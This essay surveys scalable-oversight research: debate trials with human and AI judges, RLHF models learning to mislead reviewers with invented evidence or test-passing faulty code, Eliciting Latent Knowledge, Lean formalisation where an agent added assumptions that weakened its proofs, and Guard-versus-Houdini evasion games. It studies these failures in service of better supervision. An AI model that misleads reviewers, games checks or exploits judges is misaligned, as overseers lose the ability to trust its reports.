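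Sandwiching experiments are limited because they need experts, and researchers worry most about tasks where no human expert is good enough. A technique that fails in these experiments will probably fail in such tasks too, but one that succeeds may not carry over, because it has been tested only on a model that experts could still correct.

### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to make up for missing expertise. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides which is right. Each system is rewarded only when the judge chooses its answer.

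Suppose one system defends a false total that rests on 1,000 lines of arithmetic. The judge doesn't have time to check every line, but the other system gains by pointing to the one with the mistake, so the judge has to check only that line. The proposal works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues showed that if both systems play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle a class of questions that computer scientists believe is much larger than the class she could settle by checking one system's answer.

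Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. In the best-known early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that human judges who couldn't see the text were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

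In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using AI judges. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debaters can quote a hidden text, which gives the judge solid evidence to weigh, but an expert's advantage over a layperson is rarely something she can quote.

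### The newest trials with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. They recruited 507 people online and asked each to choose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the question in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the person chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

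| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, answers combined in a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 57.6%, but a debate that merely confused everyone would have raised it to about 50%, because guessing is right half the time. The published percentages imply 92 judges in this group, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report a larger sample that includes people who watched the debates before a group discussion. In that sample, 61.3% of the judgements were right, which is unlikely to be luck.

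People also had some idea of when to trust their own verdicts. When they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, they were right 74% of the time. Discussing the debate with others did not make people more accurate, and accuracy was highest when they voted without discussion.

An earlier trial had a similar result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3.

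AI judges could relieve the shortage of human attention if debate helped them as much as it helps people, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results. When the judges were assigned no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72% to 48%, about what guessing would give.

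The paper's title could mislead readers, because GPT-5.2 and Claude were still right far more often than people. The models did better because they already knew most of the answers. In the COVID-19 trial, AI judges that played assigned characters also did better than people, at 78.5% against 70.1%. A judge that already knows the answer doesn't need a debate, so for questions beyond the judge's knowledge, the gain from debate is more informative than the final score.

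Panels of AI judges tended to follow the majority, even when it was wrong. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had a wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, lone correct judges abandoned their answers 18.7% of the time and lone wrong judges corrected theirs 25.8% of the time. Combining judges therefore works better when they have different weaknesses.

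### Training on people's approval

Reviewers' mistakes matter more when developers use the reviewers' verdicts for training. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and reviewers approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The model's approval rate is 60%. Then suppose training makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that reviewers approve 65% of them, but doesn't make any more answers right. Approval rises to 72.5%, which looks like progress, but the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 33% to 45%.

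*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in a standard training process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. People had a few minutes to judge either a computer program or an answer to a question about a long passage. After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often than before, and wrong programs 18 points more often.

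Some models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and others wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried on them, though nobody had trained them to mislead. The effect may be larger or smaller in current systems, because the models are now old and the time limits made errors easier to miss. But the experiment shows why a rising approval rate can't prove that supervision is working. To check that, developers need correct answers from another source, as the researchers had.

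Debate could reduce this problem because the opposing system gains by exposing a misleading answer, but this discourages false claims only if the opponent can find them and the judge takes its objections into account. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of training with debate. In one, Kenton and colleagues reported that it led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, it improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

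### Information that never reaches the supervisor

The wrong answers in that experiment contained evidence that they were wrong, which a better reader with more time could have found. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder situation in which even a perfect reader would be fooled.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery, and the owners watch through a camera. A part of the system called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the owners choose plans whose forecast video looks good. But one sequence might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the forecast video would still look good. To forecast it accurately, the predictor may have had to represent the fact that the diamond is gone,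 but that information isn't in the video.

The owners could train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where people think they know the answer. A reporter would do well on these cases if it either translated what the predictor represents into an honest answer or worked out what a person watching the video would believe and gave that answer.

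Suppose people label 1,000 training cases, 990 of them correctly and 10 incorrectly because a camera trick fools them. The honest reporter disagrees with the 10 wrong labels and scores 990. The reporter that imitates human belief scores 1,000, so training favours it. Removing the 10 mislabelled cases only produces a tie, because the two reporters then give the same answers throughout training. They differ only when a new trick fools people, which is when the owners need the truth.

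More labels of the same kind can't distinguish an honest reporter from one that imitates people, so researchers have looked for other ways to favour the honest one. One idea is to penalise complicated reporters, but this could favour the imitator, which needs only a model of what people believe. An honest reporter has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, which may be very complicated if the two differ as much as Hewitt and colleagues expect. Christiano, Cotra and Xu rejected a proposal if they could think of any plausible situation in which it failed, so a method that doesn't meet their standard may still work on the systems people build.

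People can already read some of the information that a model does not disclose, as the Jacobian lens showed with the fabricated search results. But the researchers in that experiment knew that the results were fake. The vault's owners have to decide whether a worrying internal signal is right when everything else they can see suggests that the diamond is safe.

An experiment could come closer to the owners' position if one team planted tricks it understood and a second team trained the reporter without knowing about them. An honest report about a new trick would be good evidence for the method. If the reporter instead repeated what the second team believed, the method would have failed, even with a perfect score in training.

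### Checking a proof without following it

People can sometimes check work they couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes many attempts, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. The checker doesn't need to know how the numbers were found or trust whoever found them.

Mathematical proofs can be hard to check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees couldn't certify it as a whole, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

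Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, makes such checks possible. It represents a mathematical statement as a type, which specifies what a program must produce, and a proof as a program of that type. A small core program called the kernel checks every step. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept that the formal statement is true without following the proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it. For this one kind of work, people can rely on a result even when they lack the attention or expertise to check it themselves.

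In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions. By late November, the Lean versions covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

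Mathematicians must read the rest themselves. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

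Readers are in a harder position when a company withholds a proof. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company hasn't released the 1,147-page proof, and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before the company releases it. Until then, outsiders can't read the proof or check it themselves.

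### Proving the statement that people meant

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that the statement means what the mathematician had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this problem using the basic theorem that a continuous function on a closed, bounded set of numbers reaches a highest value somewhere in the set.

| Version | What it says | What goes wrong |
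|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If the set isn't empty, some point in it has a value at least as high as every other point's | Nothing |
| Missing condition | The same, but without requiring that the set isn't empty | It is false, because an empty set has no points |
| Reversed order | For every point in the set, some point has a value at least as high | It is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself |

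A sound checker would expose the missing condition, because the statement is false without it and so can't be proved. But the version with the reversed order is easy to prove and has almost no content. A supervisor who sees only that Lean accepted the proof might think the system had proved the intended theorem.

Such errors are common when AI systems write the formal statements. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as valid code, but two AI judges agreed that the meaning was right for only 57.7%. People reviewed all the rejected translations and confirmed that most contained real errors. By their count, more than a quarter of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong.

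Most of the agent's improvement in producing valid code came from Lean's feedback, but nearly half of this improvement came from translations that the judges rejected. As with training on approval, working towards an incomplete check produced outputs that passed the check but were wrong.

Stating a theorem can also be more error-prone than proving it. Experts who corrected AI-generated material for *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, had to revise 31% of the formal statements but only 15% of the formal proofs.

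Better systems reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used teams of AI agents to translate 20 research papers on optimisation into Lean, including agents that compared each formal statement with the original and repaired it. Every project passed Lean's check. Four experts then reviewed the translations, with two reading each paper, and judged 473 of the 494 items faithful. The other 21 had also passed Lean's check, and six of them came from one paper.

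In Bai and colleagues' system, an agent that repeatedly failed to prove a statement could add an assumption to it. Sometimes this restored a condition that the original paper stated elsewhere, but at other times the agent assumed a key fact it was supposed to prove. The proof was then valid but proved a weaker claim, and only someone who compared that claim with the paper could tell.

Even when a formal statement is correct, the written proof that accompanies it may not be. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the expression $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ and a faulty proof, which claimed that the expression equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. It equals $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, which established the statement but not the argument they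 had supplied.

Bastounis and colleagues found larger mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one point, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who reads the paper to learn why the result is true may therefore be reading an argument that nobody has checked.

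Bastounis and colleagues also argue that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This means no method can always work, but it doesn't show how often methods fail in practice. Bai and colleagues' 95.7% is a more useful guide to that, at least for papers in one field with a library of background results built for them.

Formal checking therefore lets the supervisor review the statement instead of the proof. This saves a lot of work when the statement is a few lines long and the proof fills hundreds of pages. It helps much less with most everyday requests. A company might prove that a booking program never charges a card twice, but it can't write a formal statement of everything a traveller would object to. The limits that people forgot to mention in AM-Bench would also be missing from a formal specification.

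### Can supervision keep pace with stronger systems?

Optimists argue that if checking an answer is much easier than finding it, a supervisor can judge the work of a far more capable system. Debate would extend this to answers that have no quick check, because the opponent reduces a long argument to one disputed step.

The main objection to debate, called the obfuscated arguments problem, is that an argument can contain a flaw nobody can locate. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many claims that are hard to check. The opponent may know that one of them is false but not which one. If it challenges one of 1,000 claims at random, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing the false one. The judge can't reject every argument whose opponent says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat any long, correct argument too.

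*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks the question into claims. The estimator, Bob, only gives a probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks an estimate to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In a simplified case, Bob suspects that one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false but can't tell which, so he gives each a 99.9% probability of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is only about 37% ($0.999^{1000}$), so he can doubt her conclusion without rejecting any particular claim. To beat him, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, but if she can't settle the claims either, she has no better estimate to offer.

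The same caution can make an honest prover fail. If all 1,000 claims are true but Bob can't verify them, his estimates imply only a 37% chance that her conclusion holds. The method therefore requires her to find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates are slightly off. An argument with several independent lines of evidence can be stable, but a chain of 1,000 essential steps is not.

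Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, but the method may not be useful because people may be unable to get a correct argument accepted. It isn't known how many hard questions have stable arguments. Long mathematical proofs often don't look stable, though formal checking can help with those. The result is also about what an honest estimator could do, and training might not produce one. If a human judge makes systematic errors on the claims that remain at the end of the debate, a dishonest debater can learn to exploit those errors.

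Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. They set up games between a Guard, which tries to supervise, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to evade it. From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating for each role, like the ratings of chess players. If $E_G$ is the Guard's rating and $E_H$ is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

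$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The Guard's chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when its rating is 200 points lower, and 9% when it is 400 points lower. These ratings measure skill at the game, which doesn't always rise at the same rate as general ability. A game whose rules favour the Guard can therefore make up for a large gap in general ability.

Supervision succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games, which involved hidden roles (Mafia), malicious code and simulated war. When the supervised system was 400 points ahead of its supervisor in general ability, Engels and colleagues put the success rate at about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the others. All the rates fell as the supervised system became stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also notes this decline.

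These results count against the idea that any form of supervision will keep pace by itself, though they don't show that supervision must fail. The supervisor's success depended heavily on the rules of the game, and better rules might improve it further. But even in debate, the supervisor failed almost half the time at that gap, which would be unacceptable for a system that could cause irreversible harm. The games are also simplified, and AI models played the supervisors, so the rates can't be applied directly to people.

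Sandwiching experiments would support the hopeful view if non-experts with debate came close to expert accuracy without a hidden text. They would also need to stay close as the debaters became stronger and trained for longer against the same judges. It would weaken the hopeful view if the judges' accuracy fell with that training while their confidence held steady or rose, as happened to people's ability to spot wrong work in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study.

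Formal proofs could help test the objection about hidden flaws. Researchers could take long proofs that Lean has verified, plant one subtle error in some of them, and have systems debate the written versions without access to Lean. The researchers would know which proofs were sound even where no expert could follow them. If honest debaters kept defeating the flawed proofs and successfully defending the sound ones as the proofs got longer, that would be strong evidence for debate. If judges accepted both kinds at similar rates, the objection would hold for at least this kind of argument.
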